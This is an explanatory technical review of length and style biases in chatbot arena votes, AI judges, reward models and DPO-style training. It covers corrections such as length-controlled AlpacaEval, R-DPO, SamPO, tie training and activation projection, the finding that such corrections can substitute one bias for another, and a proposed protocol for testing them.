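These effects are modest. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% win rate to 52.6%. The estimates for lists and headings shrink sharply when other features are added to the regression because the features usually appear together, so no column isolates the effect of adding a list. Bold text and varied vocabulary were the most consistent predictors.

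Length mattered less when answers were already long. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. This fits with extra text being useful up to a point, but voters who favor length regardless of usefulness could also stop noticing it in long answers.

Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. Voters may rely less on visible cues once they have seen more of each model. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups could differ in other ways.

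### Why an adjusted ranking isn't automatically truer

Suppose model A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than model B's, and A wins 52% of their contests. Adjusting for length with the Compar:IA estimate attributes A's whole lead to length and ranks the two models equally. The votes alone can't show whether this removes a bias toward padding or a real advantage, such as A covering cases that B leaves out.

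Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, which adjusts for style by default, the adjustment raised GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and lowered Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more plausible because of what they already believed about the models.

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use human votes. For 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635. The formatting adjustment slightly lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but none of the differences was statistically clear. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium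 were missing from the comparison with the index, so it couldn't test the most striking changes. Capability benchmarks don't measure everything people want from an answer, but these results give no reason to treat the adjusted ranking as the correct one.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. They also suggest that arenas randomly vary the formatting of answers with the same content, to test whether formatting itself changes votes.

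### Correcting an AI judge

An earlier correction, from 2024, applied the same idea to an AI judge. AlpacaEval was a popular benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compared a chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. Its designers had not corrected for length because people showed similar biases on their data, but developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own usual answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

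Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, predicted the judge's preference for model $m$ over baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ with the following log-odds:

$$(\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi_m\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{length difference}}{\text{its standard deviation}}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x.$$

The first term compares the models' general quality, and the last accounts for prompts that suit one model better than the other. The $\tanh$ flattens the effect of large length differences, so a difference of three standard deviations counts only 1.3 times as much as a difference of one. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

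The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models ($p=0.07$). Since Chatbot Arena used human votes, this suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's judgments favoured longer answers more than people's votes did. People's votes may also have been biased toward length, but this comparison can't show whether they were, because the researchers used those votes as the standard.

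The formula also gave developers a new way to cheat by cutting off a model's answers to prompts it handled badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to the answers' short length. Dubois and colleagues countered this with a mild penalty on $\phi_m$, so the regression attributes poor results to the model before it attributes them to length.

### Reward models can exaggerate people's preferences

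*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also uses its edited pairs, which vary one attribute at a time, to compare people with reward models directly. The strengthened attributes correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but clearly positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). Four open reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, disagreed with the majority of human raters on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than 50% of pairs, which is worse than random guessing.

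The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The gap was larger for flattery, where AI judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Part of the bias toward length and style arises when a reward model fits raters' votes and learns to give higher scores for any feature that tends to accompany good answers. More careful raters wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't come from rater error.

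### A length term in DPO

R-DPO, the method of Park and colleagues, subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ from the reward for every token. The ideal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha|y|}{\beta}\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. Solving for $r$ and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the loss

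$$-\log\sigma\big(u+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big),$$

where $u$ is again the winner's DPO score minus the loser's. The new term occupies the same place as BA-DPO's bias term, but the developer chooses $\alpha$ instead of estimating it from the votes. Suppose $\alpha=0.01$ and one answer is 50 tokens longer. At the start of training, a vote for the longer answer then has a weight of 0.38 instead of DPO's 0.5, and a vote for the shorter one has a weight of 0.62.

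Park and colleagues tested R-DPO with Pythia-2.8B on the dialogue and summary datasets. Although chosen responses in these datasets were only slightly longer than rejected ones, ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. R-DPO kept lengths much closer to those of the starting model. At the same penalty strength, its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, didn't differ significantly from DPO's. That may understate R-DPO's benefit, because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. For a fairer comparison, they gave ordinary DPO a stronger penalty so that its answers matched R-DPO's in length. R-DPO's win rate was then higher by close to 20% for dialogue and 15% for summaries.

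The length term also changed how training on dialogue progressed. Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers in the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked at that point. R-DPO's win rate kept rising over two passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long. DPO may have learned the easy preference for length first and made little progress after that.

The main weakness is that every token carries the same penalty. Dialogue answers averaged about 80 tokens, so $\alpha=0.01$ usually changed the reward little. The median answer on Compar:IA has 691 tokens, and two such answers can easily differ by 300. The same setting would subtract 3 more from the longer answer's reward, enough to outweigh a large advantage in quality. A developer therefore has to choose $\alpha$ again for each kind of data. On MultiPref, R-DPO overcorrected even at a quarter of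 its published strength.

### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the DPO loss itself encourages long answers. A response's DPO score is a sum over its tokens:

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y^t\mid x,y^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^t\mid x,y^{<t})}.$$

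Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02, and the chosen response has 200 tokens while the rejected one has 100. With $\beta=0.1$, their scores are 0.4 and 0.2, so the chosen response leads by 0.2 only because it has more tokens. If the shorter response had been chosen, its lead would have been −0.2.

Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, removes this difference by scoring both responses on the same number of tokens. If the shorter response has 100 tokens, SamPO draws 100 at random from the longer one and ignores the rest. In the example, both scores become 0.2. Dividing each score by its response's length would also work, but it smooths out differences between tokens that they wanted to keep.

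The explanation that answers grow longer because inflated scores contribute more to training is incomplete. DPO gives a vote less weight when the winner is already far ahead, so any pull toward long answers must come from their greater number of tokens, each of which adds to the training signal.

Park and colleagues also found that DPO scores had little or no relation to length in the training data, but that length explained 30–46% of the variation in scores on answers written by the trained policy. Summing scores over tokens may also explain this finding. On a policy's own answers, each token adds a positive amount to the score on average, because that average is a Kullback-Leibler divergence. Longer answers would therefore tend to score higher even if training had taught the policy nothing about length. Park and colleagues instead interpret the finding as a length bias that appears outside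 the training data.

Across three models with 2.8 to 13 billion parameters, SamPO improved on DPO by 5–12%. But it addresses only the bias from summing over different numbers of tokens. If raters prefer long answers, training with SamPO can still raise the probability of each token in those answers, which preserves the preference. This may be why its answers on MultiPref were longer than DPO's. Sampling tokens also breaks the exact link between DPO and the reward objective, because DPO's derivation uses the probability of the whole response.

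### Separate scores for length and quality

ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues published in 2024, makes the correction in the reward model. The network has two output layers, or heads, which produce a quality score $q$ and a length score $\ell$. Training fits their sum to the votes:

$$-\log\sigma\big([q(y_w)+\ell(y_w)]-[q(y_l)+\ell(y_l)]\big).$$

Extra loss terms push $\ell$ to correlate with length and $q$ to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on $q$ alone. Park and colleagues describe R-DPO as the DPO counterpart of ODIN, and report that ODIN improved performance when length was taken into account.

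ODIN doesn't require the developer to choose a per-token length penalty, but it makes the strong assumption that quality $q$ is uncorrelated with length, so that long answers in the training data are no better on average than short ones. Where long answers are more complete, the length head's score includes the value of that completeness, which is lost when the developer discards the head.

### Training on edited pairs

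A developer can leave the loss function unchanged and instead add comparisons in which the response with the attribute is rejected. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests this approach, called counterfactual data augmentation. The researchers selected training pairs in which neither response showed the attribute. They used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, for example by padding the text, and kept the original preference label. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs together with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

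| Attribute | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement rose for lists and flattery because the extra training overcorrected. The reward models had already scored lists about as favorably as people did and flattery somewhat less favorably, and the new pairs moved them further from people's choices.

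This risk arises because the attribute always appears in the losing response, so training on these pairs shifts the model against the attribute rather than to neutrality. The size of the shift depends on how many such pairs the developer adds.

### Training on ties

A tie avoids pushing in one direction. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, add pairs of equally good responses that differ in an irrelevant attribute, and choose the winner of each pair at random. If $m$ is the difference between the two DPO scores, the average loss on a tie is

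$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

This is smallest at $m=0$, where the relative odds of the two responses are the same as in the reference policy. Ties therefore discourage a new preference for length but preserve any that the reference policy already had.

According to the paper, DPO may learn to reward an irrelevant attribute because it is more common in winning responses or because it accompanies qualities that people value. In a linear approximation, the learned weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average difference between winners' and losers' features and $\Sigma$ describes how those differences vary together. Moya and colleagues show that either condition usually gives the attribute some weight, however much data the developer collects.

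However, the two effects cancel exactly if votes follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on qualities that the policy can measure. The attribute then gets no weight, even if it is strongly correlated with quality. So the correlation causes lasting harm only when the attribute helps predict votes even after accounting for the measured qualities, for example because a network detects length more easily than accuracy.

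The theory assumes that raters themselves ignore the attribute, but ties also weaken a preference that raters do have. Suppose a fraction $w$ of the pairs are ordinary votes, and the attribute's variance is $v$ times as large in the ties as in the votes. In the simplest case, its learned weight shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{w}{w+(1-w)v}.$$

With $w=0.75$ and $v=5$, the factor is 0.375, so a shared length bias of 0.5 would fall to about 0.19. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the reduced bias would still multiply the odds of a long answer by about 6.5, compared with about 148 for the original bias.

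In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, chose between two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better. Irrelevant details, such as building age and lobby size, were correlated with quality in training. The blog post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* gives street numbers as another example. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel.

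| Training | Same pattern as in training | Pattern removed | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Ties helped considerably when the pattern changed and did no harm when it stayed the same. An ordinary test set would not have shown this benefit, because the pattern still holds there.

The push from a tie is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, so it grows with the score difference between the two responses and is zero when the policy already scores them equally. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model on the ordinary votes first, then selects the ties with the largest score differences. With the pattern reversed, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy on a version of the hotel task, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, the safer response always won, but in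 training it usually also contained more emoji. Selection raised accuracy on this task from 59.3% to 68.4%. A rule that needs more computation, because it also estimates how the rest of the model will readjust, did no better.

Neither paper tested ties on ordinary chatbot comparisons, where it is harder to know that two responses are equally good. A developer who declares an answer and its longer version a tie supplies the missing constant by setting the value of the extra text to zero. Selecting the pairs with the largest score differences could make mistakes worse, because if some edits accidentally damage an answer, a good model will give those pairs large score differences and the rule will choose them first.

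### Removing length from a reward model's activations

A developer can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Before the model outputs a score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, or activations, which we can treat as a vector $h$. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, collect these vectors for wordy and concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, that represents wordiness. They then remove that direction from every response:

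$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

The reward model calculates its score from $h_{\text{new}}$, so wordiness along this direction can no longer affect it.

They tested the method on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer without changing whether it is correct. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer, and a wordy correct answer, with average lengths of 184, 171, and 477 words respectively. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or wordy.

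All five reward models failed this test, but in different ways. An older model based on DeBERTa usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, had the opposite bias, often preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Removing the wordiness direction significantly reduced the bias in both kinds of model.

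Correlating rewards with length would have missed the overcorrection. On RewardBench 2, a broad set of prompts, the newer model Skywork-Llama-8B had a positive correlation of 0.267 between reward and length, which looks like a mild preference for long answers. A developer who tried to reduce that correlation to zero would have made the model penalise length even more. Removing the wordiness direction raised the correlation slightly, to 0.305, while for the DeBERTa model it lowered the correlation from 0.611 to 0.067.

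The correction had little effect on the reward models' general accuracy, which fell from 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, their average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and colleagues also tested selection on open-ended prompts, using a new direction built from similar prompts instead of the one from mathematics. They didn't train a policy on the corrected rewards.

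The method works best when a single direction captures most of the bias. Fein and colleagues also used it to try to remove agreement with the user, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with correct ones.

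## How to tell whether a correction worked

Researchers usually judge a correction by having the reward model score a fixed set of test responses before and after it. For a length correction, for example, they conclude the bias is gone if length influences the scores less and the reward model still picks the better response as often. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that corrections with the same test results can change the trained policy in very different ways, including by replacing the old bias with a new one.

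*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) gives a recent example of the usual evidence. The researchers reweighted the training pairs of a 9-billion-parameter reward model to make it rely less on style, then tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in several styles. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard pairs, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the right answer is. Overall accuracy hardly changed. *SteerRM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another correction, with an average gain of 7.3 points on the hard pairs across six reward models and no overall loss.

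A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both kinds of pair, so the narrower gap is progress on these test responses. But Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy, so their results don't show what a chatbot would learn from the corrected rewards.

### Two sets of responses

The test distribution is the mix of prompts and responses on which researchers evaluate a reward model. The policy's own distribution consists of prompts and the trained policy's answers to them. The two can differ a lot, because the policy starts from a particular reference policy and training then moves it toward high-scoring answers.

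Lamparth and colleagues define success by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check whether true quality changed, and whether the average changed for any irrelevant attribute other than the one the correction targets.

| True quality | No other irrelevant attribute changes | Another irrelevant attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
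| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A length correction overcorrects if it removes useful detail along with the padding. It substitutes one bias for another if, for example, the answers become shorter but more flattering. It counts as having no effect if quality and the other attributes stay the same, even if the answers become shorter.

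### Why a fixed test set can't tell the outcomes apart

The proof uses an artificial case that is simple enough to solve exactly. Describe each response by three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy matters for true quality, but the reward model adds up all three:

$$r=\text{length}+\text{confidence}+\text{accuracy}.$$

The correction subtracts length, which leaves confidence plus accuracy. In the test set, the three attributes are uncorrelated.

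Now suppose that in the reference policy's answers each attribute follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the attributes may be correlated. If the reward gives attribute $k$ a weight of $w_k$, the ideal policy's average for attribute $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\,\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(j,k).$$

The correction reduces the weight on length from 1 to 0, so the average of attribute $j$ changes by

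$$-\frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\text{length},j)}{\beta}.$$

If a policy's longer answers tend to be more hedged, rewarding length makes the policy hedge more. Removing that reward therefore makes it sound more confident. The table shows the results for five reference policies with $\beta=1$.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
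|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

The test set, reward model and correction are the same in every row, so each test response has the same attributes, true quality, uncorrected score and corrected score in every row. Any statistic calculated from these numbers, such as accuracy or the correlation between reward and length, is also the same. Adding more test responses or attributes wouldn't help, because the outcome depends on how attributes vary together in the reference policy's answers. Measuring only the length of the policy's answers wouldn't help either, because length falls by one standard deviation in every row.

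In the published proof, length and the second attribute are positively correlated, so the second attribute falls when the correction removes length. Lamparth and colleagues still call this substitution because their definition counts a change in either direction. In the table, the correlation is negative, to show a case where the second bias grows.

A researcher can sample answers from both policies, measure the changes in confidence and accuracy directly, and use them to determine the correction's outcome. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, but it is hard to do in practice because the researcher needs a measure of true quality that doesn't come from the biased votes.

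The impossibility result has an exception. If the test responses come from the reference policy, a researcher who knows the penalty strength $\beta$ can weight each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is its score, and estimate what the trained policy would write. This works poorly when the penalty is weak. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that scores 1 point higher than another gets about 22,000 times as much weight, so a few responses dominate the estimate.

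Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward gap leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling the penalty strength, so a researcher might credit the correction with an improvement that a stronger penalty alone would have produced.

Attributes vary together in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had asked Reddit whether they were in the wrong. In each case, Reddit users had decided that they were. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty could favour sycophancy. However, when the models gave a separate one-word verdict on each case, siding with the person was not reliably linked to the length of the full response.

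### A length penalty in training

The main experiment tests whether substitution happens in practice. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The rewards came from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, minus a length penalty:

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

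Four models were trained from different random seeds at each of three settings, $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8. With $\lambda=8$, an extra 50 tokens lowered an answer's score by 4 points.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and on open questions from TriviaQA. For each open question, the model also stated the probability that its answer was right. Calibration error measures how far these probabilities are from the actual success rates. In a separate test of sycophancy, a simulated user challenged the model's answers, and the researchers counted how often the model abandoned a correct one.

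| Measure | Starting model | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error, in points | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

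The strongest penalty made answers shorter without lowering multiple-choice accuracy, but it made the model less accurate on open questions and more confident in its answers. The model's stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They reason that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and that reward models favour confident answers, as other studies have found. They didn't check whether the reward model's preference for confidence explains the change in this policy.

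Stated confidence rose by 4 points and accuracy fell by 15, so most of the extra overconfidence comes from the model being wrong more often. The penalty may have damaged the model's answers in some other way, and the rise in confidence may be a smaller side effect. The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at $\lambda=8$ runs from 29% to 52%.

There was also little length bias to remove, since training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the average answer. The milder penalty more than reversed this increase, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. The clear harm appeared only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length. The experiment shows that a strong length penalty can do damage that a multiple-choice test doesn't detect, but it used one policy, one reward model and one set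 of training prompts, so it doesn't show how often moderate corrections have this effect.

### Published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections on five reward models. Each model picked the best of 64 responses to each prompt, before and after the correction. One correction, from Huang and colleagues, estimates how reward rises with length across all the responses and subtracts that trend. On general prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, so it appears to have worked.

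That correlation pools answers to different prompts, but selection only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correction slightly raised the average strength of the correlation, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the reward models switched from scoring longer answers higher to scoring shorter ones higher. An AI judge then compared the answers chosen with and without the correction, adjusting for length. The corrected choices won significantly less than half the time for two reward models (48.7% and 48.2%) and slightly more than half the time for two others. The correction also reduced one reward model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 71.5% to 67.9%.

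The other correction, Fein and colleagues' removal of a wordiness direction, weakened the within-prompt correlation on general prompts for all five reward models. Choices made with the correction won more than half the time for four of the models, but only 46.2% for the fifth. Most of these differences are small, but they show that the same correction can help one reward model and harm another, and that one can't predict from the pooled correlation which will happen.

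Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training, and found none with enough evidence to establish success as they define it:

- Five had at least one setting in which quality fell, although for two of these the evidence comes only from the retest.
- Twelve reported better results from a policy or from best-of-$N$ selection, but didn't measure enough other attributes to rule out substitution.
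- Thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

None of the 30 measured whether the policy had become more confident. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, the survey counts R-DPO among the five because its win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45% at one penalty strength. Park and colleagues described that fall as not statistically significant, and their GPT-4 judge's bias toward long answers may explain part of it.

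Wang and colleagues' reweighting had a side effect that did not show up in the overall score. On harmless requests that a model should answer, the reward model's accuracy fell by 44 points when the good answer was the longer one. The researchers traced much of this to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Reducing the weight of those pairs weakened the preference for length but also made the reward model favour refusals. They found the problem by breaking the test set into categories, so a fixed test can reveal side effects on the responses it contains if researchers look for them.

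### How strict the standard is

Much of the survey's negative result comes from its strict definition of success. A correction that makes answers more accurate but slightly more formal counts as a success with a side effect, and many developers would gladly use it. Full success requires every other irrelevant attribute to stay exactly the same, which is unlikely with any real change in training.

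Lamparth and colleagues suggest ignoring changes smaller than the margin of error. But the margin of error depends on the size of the study, so researchers who follow this rule can miss a serious side effect in a small study or flag a trivial one in a very large study. Tracking many attributes also produces false alarms. With ten independent attributes and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Researchers could avoid the first problem and reduce the second by setting a tolerance for each attribute in advance, based on how large a change would matter to users.

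Whether a correction appears to have worked also depends on which attributes researchers track. In the main experiment, someone who measured only length, multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy would have concluded that the penalty was harmless. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a good result can show only that no substitution occurred among the measured attributes. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

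A language model can suggest other attributes to track. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one to propose reasons why a reward model scored one response above another. To test a reason, they add the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. For one reward model, both edits changed the reward as predicted for 48% of proposals from the best version of their model and 36% of GPT-4o's. These tests use existing responses, so a developer would still have to measure the suggested attributes in the policy's own answers.

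Someone must also decide which attributes are irrelevant. For example, confidence is useful when the model is right, and we can't tell from the votes how much of it is desirable. An average can also stay the same when the model's behavior changes. If half the answers are wrong, confidence could rise from 70% to 90% on the wrong ones and fall from 90% to 70% on the right ones, leaving the average at 80%.

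Test accuracy is still a useful first filter. The impossibility proof shows that identical test scores can occur with different outcomes, but not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The rank correlation between a reward model's test accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.75 for best-of-$N$ selection and 0.61 for PPO. Test accuracy may predict quality less well when the label errors are systematic.

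A poor test score can also be misleading. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), correcting for a bias related to paragraphs lowered accuracy on the test pairs meant to show the correction's benefit, but it improved results on later tests of alignment.

Evidence from a policy's own answers is stronger, even when it covers few attributes. If a corrected policy gives more correct answers, it has improved at that task, whatever else has changed. Human preference for its answers is weaker evidence because the raters may share the bias that the correction was meant to remove.

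### A protocol for testing a correction

The following steps combine the recommendations in *Reward Bias Substitution* with a planted bias, which supplies the known answer that ordinary votes lack.

1. Plant a known bias in the training votes, as Ferrara and colleagues did with names, and vary its strength. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), for example, trained models on biased and unbiased preferences mixed in ratios of 1:1, 3:1 and 5:1. The planted attribute should be correlated with at least one other attribute, because a correction for an isolated attribute gives substitution little chance to appear.
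2. Train one policy on the clean votes, one on the biased votes, and one on the biased votes with the correction, using several random seeds for each. Best-of-$N$ selection is a cheaper but rougher substitute. Report how much the correction changes the spread of the rewards, and also try it at partial strength. If a weaker version improves quality and the full version doesn't, the correction was too strong. If no version helps, it may be removing something useful.
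3. Measure several attributes in each policy's own answers, including length, stated confidence, agreement with the user and formatting. Choose the attributes and tolerances before looking at the results.
4. Check quality against correct answers, or against trusted raters who don't share the planted bias. An AI judge that resembles the reward model is a poor choice, because it may reward the same mistakes.
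5. Repeat the test with a second reference policy from a different model family, and report the results separately. The same correction can succeed with one policy and fail with another if length accompanies different qualities in their answers.
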